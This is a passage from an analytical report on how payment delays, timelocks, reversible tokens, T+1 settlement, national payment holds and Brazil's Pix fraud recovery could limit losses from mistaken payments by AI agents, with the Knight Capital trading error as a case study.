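| Stablecoin freeze, no fixed period | Anyone can ask, but only the issuer can act | Usually a court order or a request from the authorities | The issuer can freeze later accounts, but not other currencies |

### Timelocks

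A timelock comes closest to the hold described at the start, in which the traveler can cancel freely for an hour. The owner could keep her money in a program that accepts payment instructions from the agent's key but holds each payment for 24 hours. During that time, she could cancel the payment with her own key without having to prove anything.

Developers have long proposed delaying blockchain payments so that owners can reverse them, mostly to guard against theft. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) describes Reversecoin, a 2015 blockchain that put a delay between starting a payment and confirming it. The owner kept a second key offline and could use it either to reverse the payment or to confirm it at once. A related proposal for Bitcoin would create vaults whose owners have 24 hours to reverse a withdrawal. Wang and her co-authors object that a thief may steal the confirming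 key or trick the owner into using it. An agent creates a similar risk if the owner gives it the confirming key for urgent purchases, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can then skip the delay.

The period also has to end before the seller delivers. Wang and her co-authors criticize an earlier token design that let the sender reverse any payment within 30 days without giving a reason. A customer could buy a service, receive it and reverse the payment on day 28. With a timelock, the seller can see that the payment hasn't arrived and wait to do the work, unless the buyer needs it right away. An owner could limit the inconvenience by delaying only payments above, say, $500.

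Timelocks can also delay corrections. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, uses a timelock to delay changes to its own program, so a fix for a faulty change has to wait too.

### Optimistic rollups

Rollups exist because Ethereum is slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup processes payments on its own computers, and its results count as correct unless someone challenges them within a set period, usually about seven days. Withdrawals from the rollup to Ethereum have to wait until the period ends.

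Suppose the rollup's operator falsely reports that an account holding $400 is withdrawing $4,000. A challenger who has processed the same payments can dispute the report. In one common method, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation. Ethereum then runs that step to see who is right, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

Suppose the account held $5,000 and the agent withdrew $4,000 when its owner wanted $400. The calculation is correct, so a challenge would fail. Seven days would be enough time for most owners to notice the error, but the owner has no right to cancel the withdrawal. The settlement lag on a share trade has the same limitation.

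The delay doesn't apply to payments inside the rollup either. They appear complete within seconds, and the recipient can spend the money there. A recipient who wants the money on Ethereum sooner can often pay an intermediary to advance it and wait out the week in their place.

### Reversible tokens: ERC-20R and ERC-721R

ERC-20 is the standard for most tokens on Ethereum, including stablecoins, and ERC-721 is the standard for unique digital items. Wang, Wang and Boneh designed reversible versions of both, mainly to recover stolen assets. They also mention an honest mistake, in which the operators of the JUNO blockchain voted to send about $36 million to a mistyped address.

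Under the 2022 design, the owner of an account that lost tokens posts a request to freeze them, with evidence and a deposit. A program chooses perhaps 12 judges at random from a large pool, and they decide within a day or two whether to grant the request. If they agree, the program freezes the tokens and a trial begins that may last weeks or months. At the end, the judges either return the tokens to the original owner or release them to the person who held them when they were frozen.

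The suggested window is four days, but the owner has less time than that to notice a mistake because the program checks the window when the judges order the freeze. If they take two days to decide, the owner has to file within the first two. With an average detection time of 24 hours, owners would notice 86% of errors within two days under the exponential model, compared with 98% within four.

The recipient may have passed the tokens on by then, so the program traces them. Suppose the agent sends 4,000 tokens to a thief, who keeps 2,000 and sends 1,000 each to two other accounts. If the tokens are still there, the program freezes 2,000 in the first account and 1,000 in each of the others. If an account has mixed the disputed tokens with its own and made several payments, the program follows the most recent payments first. Wang and her co-authors admit that this may look unfair, but say nobody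 can tell which of the mixed tokens were the disputed ones. They prove that the method freezes exactly the disputed amount, provided nobody has redeemed any of the tokens in the meantime and no earlier freeze interferes.

An honest person may therefore lose tokens because of a mistake or theft several payments earlier. The rule is harsher for unique items, since someone who innocently buys a stolen one loses all of it.

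Tracing makes ERC-20R much better at recovering money than a request for return on FedNow, but the owner still has to persuade the judges with evidence that the transfer was unauthorized. An owner whose agent paid a stranger because of a typo might succeed. If the agent bought a filter for the wrong refrigerator, its owner would probably lose her deposit, for the same reason that a chargeback would probably fail.

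### Who accepts a token that someone can take back?

Wang, Wang and Boneh predicted that once a few important tokens were reversible, there would be a reason to make others reversible too. If both tokens in a trade are reversible, the traders can exchange them at once, because a trader who loses one token to a reversal can ask to reverse the other transfer. If only one is reversible, the trader receiving it will want to wait out the four-day reversal window before sending the other token.

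A later paper on the same design, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), expects more resistance. It argues that automated exchanges and lending services will probably refuse tokens that might disappear from their accounts, but would still like to pay out in reversible tokens to protect themselves against theft. The later design therefore makes reversibility an optional wrapper around an ordinary token, with a window of perhaps 24 hours. A recipient can use the wrapped token to pay anyone willing to take it, but has to wait for the window to close before unwrapping it. If the judges took a full day, a window this short would leave no time to freeze anything.

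The 2023 paper proposes a pool of investors for recipients who don't want to wait. The investors would buy recent tokens at a discount, pay for them with ordinary tokens, and take the risk of a reversal. Companies that analyze blockchain payments would estimate that risk. If they put it at 40%, the pool might pay 60 cents on the dollar. A supplier who had received $4,000 with a 1% risk of reversal would get about $3,960, or less if the pool was short of ordinary tokens. Waiting a day would cost the supplier about 55 cents in interest at 5% a year, so most suppliers would presumably wait.

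A thief could use the pool to escape a reversal by getting a good rating before stealing the tokens. To prevent this, an account's rating expires as soon as any tokens enter or leave it.

### Stablecoin freezes

Agents that pay on a blockchain often use stablecoins, as with the x402 protocol, and a stablecoin's issuer has powers over it that nobody has over bitcoin. The blogger kkonrad notes in *No one is touching ERC-20* that Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can already create, destroy and freeze its tokens. Paxos, another issuer, reserved the right to freeze and remove funds from people involved in "nefarious or illicit activity" when it issued a stablecoin for the exchange Binance.

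An owner whose agent sent $4,000 instead of $400 to an honest supplier has no crime to report and no right to make the stablecoin issuer act. Even if the issuer freezes the stablecoins, it has to take a further step to return the money, such as destroying the frozen tokens and creating new ones for the victim. If the recipient has already exchanged the stablecoins for ether, the issuer can't freeze the ether, only the stablecoins, which may now belong to an innocent trader.

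ChainCatcher (2025) reported that Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, said in September 2025 that the company was studying a way to reverse USDC payments after fraud or hacking. The mechanism would be a separate layer above the blockchain, so ordinary transfers would stay final. It would cover payments made by a hijacked agent, but probably not those made by an agent that misread its instructions.

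### The objection to bringing back a judge

Bitcoin was designed to let people pay each other without trusting a third party, and critics object that reversible tokens bring one back. PYMNTS's *Want to Stop Crypto Hacks?* calls the judges who would rule on reversals the biggest weakness in the ERC-20R proposal and adds that governments could coerce them.

Wang, Wang and Boneh propose paying judges the same however they vote, which removes one reason to favor either side. The judges' names stay secret until all of them have voted, so a party doesn't know whom to bribe. The program rejects any freeze outside the window, even if every judge supports it. Their 2022 paper also compares the panel of judges with existing arrangements, in which an issuer such as Paxos is the only judge. Lossless, which sells a similar recovery service for tokens, also decides alone whether to reverse a theft.

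The comparison with issuers is persuasive for stablecoins, whose users already depend on one company. It is weaker for someone who chose bitcoin or ether to avoid that dependence, although the Ethereum community rewrote the chain's records in 2016 to undo a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program. The safeguards also don't specify who admits judges to the pool. Wang and her co-authors suggest checking judges' identities, qualifications and conflicts of interest, but somebody would have to do the checking, and they leave the details to later work. They concede that bribery would be harder but still possible, and they present the design as a way to start a discussion.

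Cost may be a bigger obstacle for agents than trust. If an agent makes 120 wrong payments because it misread one price list, and each dispute goes to 12 judges, the system has to fill 1,440 panel seats. If each payment was $100, the panels would probably cost more than the errors. A judge would also need to know what the owner told the agent, which the blockchain doesn't record unless someone has stored a mandate there.

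Nakamoto expected sellers to benefit from irreversible payments and buyers to protect themselves with escrow. With escrow, the seller gets the money only after delivery, so nobody has to recover it from the seller. But a person or a program still has to decide whether the seller delivered what the buyer wanted.

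## Changes of policy: T+1 and deliberate payment holds

Regulators and financial firms have shortened the time that some transfers of money and shares take, and lengthened it for others. In 2024 the US cut the settlement time for share trades by a day. Several countries have deliberately slowed some fast payments, mostly to protect people from fraud. Each change is a natural experiment, since anyone can compare the same market before and after it. None of the changes was made with AI agents in mind, and the comparisons are rough because other rules usually changed at about the same time.

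### What the time before settlement is for

A share trade binds both sides as soon as they execute it. For most trades between US brokers, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), a clearing house owned by DTCC, then checks that the two sides' records match. If they do, it takes over the trade as central counterparty and guarantees that it will be completed. If the buyer's broker goes bankrupt overnight, the seller still gets paid. NSCC backs this guarantee with its clearing fund, a pool of margin it collects from its members.

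The guarantee rules out a general right to cancel, because NSCC would still owe the seller the money if it let a buyer withdraw. Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades, but under separate rules that don't depend on the settlement lag.

Firms use the time before settlement mainly to complete and check their records of the trade. Suppose a fund manager buys 10,000 shares through a broker on behalf of two clients. The manager tells the broker to put 6,000 in the first client's account and 4,000 in the second's, a step called allocation. The broker sends a confirmation, and the manager or the clients' custodian bank agrees to its details, a step called affirmation. If the manager typed 600 instead of 6,000, the allocations don't add up to 10,000, so someone notices and corrects the record.

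The lag also gives firms time to find the money. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at $50 on a Monday when its owner, a small firm, wanted 100. Under two-day settlement the firm had until Wednesday to find $50,000, and now it has until Tuesday. If it notices the mistake before the market closes on Monday, it can sell 900 shares that day. The two trades settle together, so the firm needs only about $5,000, plus or minus any change in the price. If it notices on Tuesday, the sale settles a day after the purchase, and the firm has to fund the whole $50,000 in between. The shorter lag took away a day for raising cash, but under either rule the firm has to notice on the day of the trade to avoid needing the full $50,000.

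### The US move to T+1

On May 28, 2024, the US moved from settling share trades two business days after the trade (T+2) to one business day after (T+1). DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), written with SIFMA and the Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, gives results up to July. DTCC (2024) also published figures for May 29, the first day of settlement under the new cycle. The earlier affirmation rates come from Markets Media's *Same Day Affirmation Needs to Rise Before T+1*.

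| Measure | Before, under T+2 | May 29, 2024 | After the move, to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCC clearing fund | $12.8 billion (average over three months) | $9.1 billion | $9.8 billion on average |
| Trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade | 69% in December 2023, 73% in January 2024 | 94.6% | Nearly 95% |
| Failed trades among those NSCC nets | 2.01% (May average) | 1.90% | 2.12% (July average) |
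| Failed trades among other deliveries | 3.24% (May average) | 2.92% | 3.31% (July average) |

The clearest gain was lower margin. The clearing fund shrank by $3.0 billion, or 23%, which freed that money for other uses. Compared with the last month before the change, when it averaged $12.2 billion, the fund shrank by 20%. In theory, the fund should shrink, because price risk grows with the square root of the time to settlement. But its size also depends on trading volume and volatility, so a comparison over a few months can't show exactly how much of the fall was due to T+1.

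Same-day affirmation rose mostly because firms began affirming by evening the trades they used to affirm the next morning. The share of trades affirmed on time rose only slightly. Under T+2, the deadline was 11:30 a.m. on the day after the trade, and about 90% of trades met it, according to A-Team Insight's *New DTCC Report Recommends Best Practices to Achieve T+1 Settlement Success*. The new deadline is 9 p.m. on the day of the trade.

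The firms that had relied least on automation improved most. Where an investment manager or custodian affirmed trades itself, the same-day rate rose from 51% in January to 88% in July. Where software matched the two sides' records and affirmed the trade automatically, the rate rose from 92% to 96%. Many of the slower firms evidently could check their records the same day, but had no strong reason to do so while the deadline was the next morning. This fits the earlier prediction that a long reversal window makes owners slower to check payments.

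### Did less correction time produce more errors?

Before the move to T+1, DTCC's *T+1 Affirmation Report* warned that firms would have only about five hours, instead of a full day, to deal with trades whose details didn't match. This might well have led to more failed trades.

This mostly didn't happen. The average failure rate in July was 0.11 percentage points higher than in May for trades that NSCC nets and 0.07 points higher for other deliveries. DTCC calls the July rates consistent with those under T+2. The differences are small enough to be ordinary monthly variation, but two monthly averages are too few to be sure.

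Correction time may still be useful despite this result, because the industry had more than three years to prepare. Over 100 participants joined working sessions, and the organizers published a playbook of the changes firms would need to make. They recommended that managers finish allocating trades by 7 p.m. and that firms lending out shares ask for them back by 11:59 p.m. on the day of a sale. Firms therefore learned to find mismatches faster as they lost time to repair them. If they had lost the day without changing their procedures, about a quarter of trades would have missed the new deadline, judging by the January figure of 73%.

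The source also calls for caution, because DTCC, SIFMA and the Investment Company Institute led the project and then assessed its success. The trade outlet FTF News reported that they had declared victory "despite ongoing settlement woes". The failure rate also leaves out what firms spent to keep it low, including on staff who now work later in the evening.

A larger limitation for agent payments is that these figures don't count mistaken orders. A trade "fails" when someone doesn't deliver the shares or the money on time. If an agent buys 1,000 shares instead of 100 and the owner pays for them, the purchase counts as a success. Affirmation could catch such an error only if the person or program affirming the trade knew what the owner had wanted. The US experience is good evidence that faster checking can make up for a lost day when the two sides' records disagree, but almost no evidence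 that it can do so when the order was wrong from the start.

### Europe in 2027 and tokenized shares

Canada, Mexico and Argentina moved to T+1 a day before the US. The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to follow on October 11, 2027, and the EU has put that date into law. The European move could be a better test of T+1 than the American one, because researchers can compare European failure rates with those in the US, where the settlement cycle isn't due to change that month.

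The organizations that led the American move to T+1 don't want to go on to same-day settlement, or T+0. DTCC argues that T+0 would require fundamentally reinventing products and processes, and could widen the gap between the US and markets with slower cycles. It cites a consultation by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, in which most respondents thought the costs of T+0 would largely outweigh the benefits. DTCC accepts that some firms may want faster settlement for part of their business, but says voluntary experiments don't show it would work for everyone.

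Those experiments include tokenized shares, which a blockchain records as digital tokens. Two traders can swap a tokenized share for money in a single step. In December 2025 staff at the SEC cleared the way for DTCC's depository to offer a limited tokenization service, and in January 2026 the New York Stock Exchange announced plans for a separate platform with immediate settlement. These projects add a faster option alongside the ordinary T+1 market.

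For an agent's owner, the one real advantage of immediate settlement is that the buyer's money has to be there before the trade, so an agent with $5,000 in its account can't buy $50,000 of shares by mistake. This limits the loss from a wrong order more reliably than a settlement lag, which gives the owner an extra day before paying but no right to refuse. The drawback is that traders lose the time to fix settlement problems and net their trades.

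### Countries that have added delays to bank transfers

Policy on bank transfers has instead moved toward payment holds because of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Because the payer approves the transfer, it passes the bank's identity checks, and on a fast payment system the money arrives before the victim has time to think.

China's version came closest to a free right to cancel. From December 1, 2016, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, delayed individuals' cash-machine transfers to other people's accounts by 24 hours, and the payer could cancel during the delay. If payers take 24 hours on average to notice an error, as in the earlier model, they would catch 63% of errors in that time.

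In 2019 the Chinese central bank let banks drop the one-day wait on certain machines, which must show the payee's partly hidden name, the account number and the amount, warn that the money will arrive at once, and ask the customer to confirm. In effect, the central bank accepted a confirmation screen as a substitute for the delay. A screen takes much less time, but it only helps with errors that the customer can recognize on it. An owner who approves an agent's payment from a similar screen would see a wrong amount but might not see that a booking is non-refundable.

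Since October 2015, bank customers in South Korea have been able to opt in to a delay of at least three hours on their transfers, and they can cancel until 30 minutes before the money is due to arrive. In the same model, the two and a half hours this leaves for cancelling would be enough to notice about 10% of errors. South Korea also makes anyone who receives a transfer of 1 million won (roughly $700) or more wait 30 minutes before withdrawing the money at a cash machine.

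The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) describes two more approaches. Singapore's banks must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after risky steps, such as activating digital banking on a new device, resetting important login details or making a first transfer to a new payee. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments. In the UK, a bank can hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty led to the instruction. The bank must tell the payer about the hold and explain why, and it can use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police.

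| Country | What waits, and for how long | Who can stop it | Does it cover an agent's honest mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, from 2016 | Cash-machine transfers to other people; 24 hours | The payer, for any reason | Yes in principle, but software agents don't use cash machines |
| South Korea, from 2015 | Transfers by customers who sign up; at least 3 hours | The payer, until the last 30 minutes | Yes, if the owner has switched on the delay |
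| Singapore | Payments after a risky change to the account; at least 12 hours | The bank | Only if the mistake happens to follow such a change |
| UK, from October 2024 | Payments the bank suspects; up to 72 more hours | The payer or the payer's bank | Only if it looks like fraud |
| India, proposed in April 2026 and later dropped | Transfers of ₹10,000 or more to individuals and small firms; 1 hour | The payer, for any reason | Yes, except for purchases from merchants |

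The UK has the longest delay in the table, but its banks can't use it to correct ordinary mistakes. A transfer of $4,000 instead of $400 to the firm's usual supplier involves no dishonesty, so the bank has no grounds for a hold. A hold would be more likely if a thief hijacked the agent and made it pay a new account. Even then, the hold protects the owner only if she sees the bank's message. If the agent also reads her email and answers routine questions from the bank, it could confirm the payment itself.

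Under Singapore's approach, an agent that connects from a new server or often pays new suppliers could trigger a cooling-off period repeatedly, whether or not it made any mistakes. Owners would have a strong incentive to look for a payment method without these delays.

No published evaluation seems to isolate the effect of any of these delays. China introduced its rule along with other measures against phone fraud, including a limit of one full-service account per person at each bank, so any of them could have caused a fall in fraud the next year. South Korea's customers chose to sign up, and people who sign up for a delay are probably more careful than average anyway. In the UK, banks had to start reimbursing most victims of this kind of fraud on October 7, 2024, about three weeks before they gained the power to hold payments for longer. Reimbursement gave banks a financial reason to stop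 more fraud by any means, so national fraud figures don't isolate the effect of the longer holds.

### India's one-hour hold

India came close to a much broader test. In April 2026, its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed that the payer's bank hold transfers of ₹10,000 or more, a little over $100, for one hour. The bank would provisionally take the money from the payer's account, and the payer could cancel for any reason. The rule would have covered individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, and exempted payments to merchants, recurring payments and checks. Payers could also skip the wait for urgent transfers or for payees they had put on a trusted list.

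The Reserve Bank of India supported the idea with figures from the national cybercrime portal. Reported digital payment frauds rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and their value rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of the reported cases but 98.5% of the value. A hold with that threshold would cover nearly all reported losses without delaying most small payments.

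The threshold would work less well for an agent that repeats a small mistake. If an agent misreads a price list and sends 120 wrong payments of ₹9,000, it costs its owner more than ₹1 million, and none of the payments is large enough to be held.

The same figures show why natural experiments with fraud are hard to interpret. The value of reported fraud roughly tripled in both 2023 and 2024, then rose by less than 1% in 2025, although no hold was in force that year. If the RBI had introduced one in January 2025, many people would have credited it with stopping the growth.

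The RBI argued for the one-hour delay largely on psychological grounds. Fraudsters keep victims under pressure, and a pause gives victims a chance to reconsider. But the RBI also noted that banks would have to build queues and a way to cancel payments, that customers would find it confusing that some transfers are instant and others aren't, and that fraudsters could persuade victims to skip the wait.

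The last of these is a serious weakness against "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police and may keep a frightened victim on a video call. A caller who can persuade someone to send large sums can probably also persuade them to tap "skip". Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports over 21,900 complaints about these scams from January to August 2026, with losses of ₹6.47 billion, or nearly ₹300,000 per complaint.

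An agent's owner could weaken the hold in the same way. If the agent had permission to add payees to the trusted list, it would presumably add any supplier whose payment was urgent, and an attacker who hijacked the agent could add their own account.

### What replaced the hour

On November 23, 2026, the RBI published draft rules without the mandatory one-hour delay. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the RBI had dropped the idea. The delay never took effect, so there is no evidence from India on whether it would have worked.

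The draft contains a narrower hold, under which a bank customer could nominate another adult to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The bank would cancel any transfer that person didn't approve within an hour. In April the RBI suggested making this compulsory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, but the draft would make it voluntary for everyone. The hold wouldn't apply to merchant payments, recurring payments or the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the phone-based network that carries most of India's digital payments by number of transactions.

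Under the April proposal, a transfer went through unless someone cancelled it, but under the November draft it fails unless someone approves it. The November rule therefore stops an agent's mistaken payment even if nobody is watching, whereas the April delay only helped if somebody caught the mistake in time. However, the November rule also blocks correct payments that nobody approves. If an agent has to pay a landlord by midnight and the nominated relative has switched off her phone, the rent doesn't arrive.

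A second approver also catches some mistakes better than others. The owner's sister would probably question a transfer of ₹80,000 to a stranger. She is less likely to know that the agent paid the tutor for fourteen lessons instead of four.

The draft's other controls limit losses without delaying payments. *RBI draft*, by MK, lists limits that customers could set per transaction, recipient, payment channel and day. Customers could also turn a channel off during chosen hours. A daily limit of ₹50,000 would stop the agent with the misread price list after five payments of ₹9,000, well before it reached 120.

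A "stop switch" would block all future payments that the customer initiates and any new payment mandates, but existing recurring mandates would keep running. If an agent's provider collects money under one of these, the owner would have to cancel it separately, and she might not realize this in a crisis. Comments on the draft close on December 14, 2026, and most of it would take effect on July 1, 2027.

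Even after that date, it will be hard to measure the effect of any one control, because other rules are changing around the same time. In June 2026 the RBI had already extended the rules that limit customers' liability, as the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (2026) describes. A wider definition of bank negligence would follow in January 2027. In September the RBI also proposed holds on the receiving side, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Banks could immediately freeze money linked to fraud in suspected mule accounts, which are accounts that criminals use to pass money on. Account holders would have 20 days to explain the transactions.

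### How much money Brazil's Pix recovers

Brazil's central bank has chosen instead to pursue stolen money after it has been sent, which makes Brazil the best source of data. The bank runs Pix, a payment system in which money arrives within seconds. Since 2021, Pix has had a special return mechanism for fraud and banks' operational errors, known by its Portuguese initials, MED.

The mechanism starts when a victim tells their bank about a fraudulent payment. The victim's bank notifies the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever is left in the account and then investigates. If it accepts the claim, the victim's bank has 72 hours to request the money. The recipient's bank returns what it froze, up to the amount of the payment.

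Banks recovered an average of only 9.3% of the value that customers contested in 2025, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's October 2025 presentation, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*. The central bank said recovery was low because fraudsters spread the money across other accounts very quickly and banks could freeze only the first account that received it.

The earlier model of a race between the payer and the payee gives a rough estimate of the payee's advantage. If the money stays in the account for s hours on average and a freeze takes m hours on average, the payer wins a share s/(s + m) of the time. If that share is 9.3%, s is about a tenth of m. So if victims and banks together took 24 hours to freeze an account, the money would typically be gone in about two and a half hours. The payee's real advantage may be somewhat smaller, because contested payments include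 claims that banks rejected, and those also count as money not recovered.

The central bank responded with a new version, MED 2.0, in which a central database traces payments beyond the first account and a program picks those most likely to have carried the stolen money. Each recipient's bank then freezes its customer's balance and has up to seven days to accept or reject the claim. In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 reais and the fraudster's own account is empty, but banks find 200 reais in one mule account, 50 in another and 800 in a third. They take only 750 of the 800, so the victim gets back exactly the amount lost.

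This kind of tracing resembles the proposed ERC-20R tokens, except that banks decide the claims instead of judges. Banks return money only along an unbroken chain of accepted claims. If one bank rejects the claim on an account, the victim can't recover money through that account from the accounts beyond it, even if those hold the stolen money.

The new rules took effect on February 2, 2026. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that victims could get money back within 11 days of contesting a payment, and that banks would now freeze an account before investigating. The central bank's presentation describes the older procedure in that order too, so the tracing is probably the more important change. Before anyone had used the rules, experts cited by Itabira Online forecast that they could reduce successful scams by up to 40%.

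There seems to be no published recovery rate for the period since February. Such a figure would also reflect several other changes. In October 2025, banks had to add a button to their apps for contesting a payment, which should lead customers to make claims sooner. Since November 2024, banks have also capped payments from unregistered devices at 200 reais each and 1,000 reais a day, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025). The central bank does collect relevant data, and its timetable (Banco Central do Brasil, 2026) includes gathering statistics on fraud reports from October 2025 to February 2026, the months after banks added the button.

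### Thieves and honest payees

Pix's 9.3% is a reasonable guide to cases where a criminal hijacks an agent and sends the money to a mule account, but it is probably much too low for ordinary mistakes. A thief expects a complaint and empties the account at once, while a supplier who receives $4,000 instead of $400 may leave the extra money there until someone does the bookkeeping. If it stays there for ten days on average and the agent's owner takes 24 hours to notice and report the error, the same formula gives a 91% chance that the money is still there. The ten days are invented, but the chance is better than even whenever an honest payee takes longer, on average, to move the money than the owner takes to report the error.

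But Pix's return mechanism excludes these cases. Itabira Online says customers can't use it for commercial disagreements, against third parties who acted in good faith, or for payments they sent to the wrong person by mistake, for example by mistyping the recipient's details. PagBrasil's *Understanding MED 2.0* (2026) says the new version is still limited to fraud, scams and coercion. An owner whose agent overpaid a supplier can't make the bank freeze the money, even though it is probably still in the supplier's account. She has to ask the supplier to return it voluntarily through Pix.

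South Korea has a scheme better suited to such mistakes. Since 2021 its deposit insurer has helped people recover money they sent to the wrong account. The insurer first asks the recipient to return the money and can go to court if the recipient refuses. This would help an owner whose agent got an account number wrong, but not one whose agent made an unwanted purchase, because in that case the money went to the intended recipient.

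An honest payee can also have a good reason to keep the money. The hotel in the first example earned its $540 under its own terms, however long the money has been in its account. A bank that froze the payment for 20 days would be punishing the hotel for the agent's choice. Rules aimed at thieves can reasonably allow a freeze on suspicion, because the delay harms an honest person only when the suspicion is wrong. With agents' mistakes, the payee would usually be honest, so nearly every freeze would harm someone who had done nothing wrong.

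A pause also helps people and agents differently. The RBI expected an hour's wait to free victims from a caller's pressure, and a person who has calmed down may cancel the transfer without any new information. If an agent has misread a price list, waiting an hour will not normally correct the error. The pause then helps only if the bank or the agent sends the details to someone else who knows what the owner wanted.

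Banks' fraud checks are a poor substitute for that person. Business Standard reports that India's Supreme Court has pressed banks to look for payments that don't fit a customer's past behavior and suspend suspicious ones. A first transfer to a stranger at 3 a.m. would stand out, but a second payment of the same $400 invoice to a supplier the firm pays every week would look normal. The bank could also mistake an agent that correctly pays 50 new suppliers in one night for a thief emptying the account.

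## Case reports: large errors and what time allowed

Reports of real errors show how long people took to notice a mistake, stop it and get the money back, which rule texts and national fraud figures do not. They are a lopsided sample, though, because a bank has little reason to announce an error it has already corrected, and errors usually become public only when they are enormous or end in court. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and reversed the credit within hours. The public learned of it ten months later, after the Financial Times had seen internal documents (Fortune, 2025). Quartz counts ten such near misses, in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money.

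The size of an error also affects how soon people notice it and how long they try to recover the money. People probably notice the famous errors sooner than they would notice an agent's ordinary ones, because an extra $81 trillion stands out in a bank's balances in a way that a second payment of a $400 invoice doesn't. A bank will also spend two years in court over $500 million, which nobody would do for $400.

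Smaller incidents are hard to count because firms define them differently. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's five largest cryptocurrency exchanges had 57 hacks and system failures between 2020 and April 2026. But one exchange included errors that only stopped users from viewing their holdings, while another counted a failure only if it affected all users for at least ten minutes. So the cases can show how an error unfolds, but not how often errors happen or what share of them people catch.

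### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, made unintended stock trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order penalizing the firm, describes what happened.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, that sent small orders until it had filled the customer's order. Knight had since moved the counter that stopped the function, and had never retested the function. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were filled, which produced 4 million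 trades in 154 stocks.

Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, so its technicians tried to repair the program while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running the old function too. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

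The detection model in the theory section counts an error as caught once someone notices it, but at Knight most of the damage came after someone noticed the error but before it was stopped. An owner who sees her agent overpaying suppliers would make the same mistake if she spent half an hour working out why before disconnecting it. An automatic stop at $2 million would have halted Knight's program at about 0.03% of the position it eventually reached.

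Knight had also missed an earlier chance to act. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so the firm didn't use the warning time, which was about twice as long as the error itself lasted.

Share trades took three business days to settle in 2012, so these trades, made on a Wednesday, were due to settle the following Monday. As under T+1, the lag gave no right to cancel, so Knight had to honor the trades and then sell the shares. Its own buying had pushed up many of the prices, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) explains that the losses appear to have come from selling the overvalued shares back at lower prices. The lag did give Knight time to raise money,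 and on the Monday it sold a large stake in itself to a group of financial firms.

### When an exchange can cancel a trade

Knight also hoped for relief under the rule on "clearly erroneous" trades, which lets US exchanges cancel a trade after it has happened. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has a parallel rule for off-exchange trades. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04* cites a definition that covers an obvious error in any term of a trade, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. But most cases depend only on how far the trade's price was from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it.

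The thresholds that applied to Knight dated from 2010. In the flash crash on May 6 of that year, the prices of many US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from pre-crash prices, a figure they chose after the event. To reduce this discretion, the SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds for most situations.

| Stocks with suspect trades within five minutes | Distance from the reference price needed to cancel |
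|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 10% for a stock priced up to $25, 5% up to $50, 3% above $50 |
| 5 to 19 | 10% |
| 20 or more | 30% |

The more stocks an error affected, the harder it became to undo, because cancelling trades also affects the traders on the other side. A trader who buys 1,000 shares from Knight might sell 1,000 shares of a similar company to limit the risk. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the trader is left with a risky bet they never chose to make. Several firms raised this problem in their comments on the 2010 rule. Four commenters wanted the exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand.

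Knight's error affected about 150 stocks, so it fell in the last row of the table, where the threshold for cancelling trades was a 30% price move. Wizzard Software far exceeded that, rising above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Harley-Davidson fell 12%, which would have been enough only if the error had affected fewer stocks, such as ten. The SEC found price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made more than half of the trades. According to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

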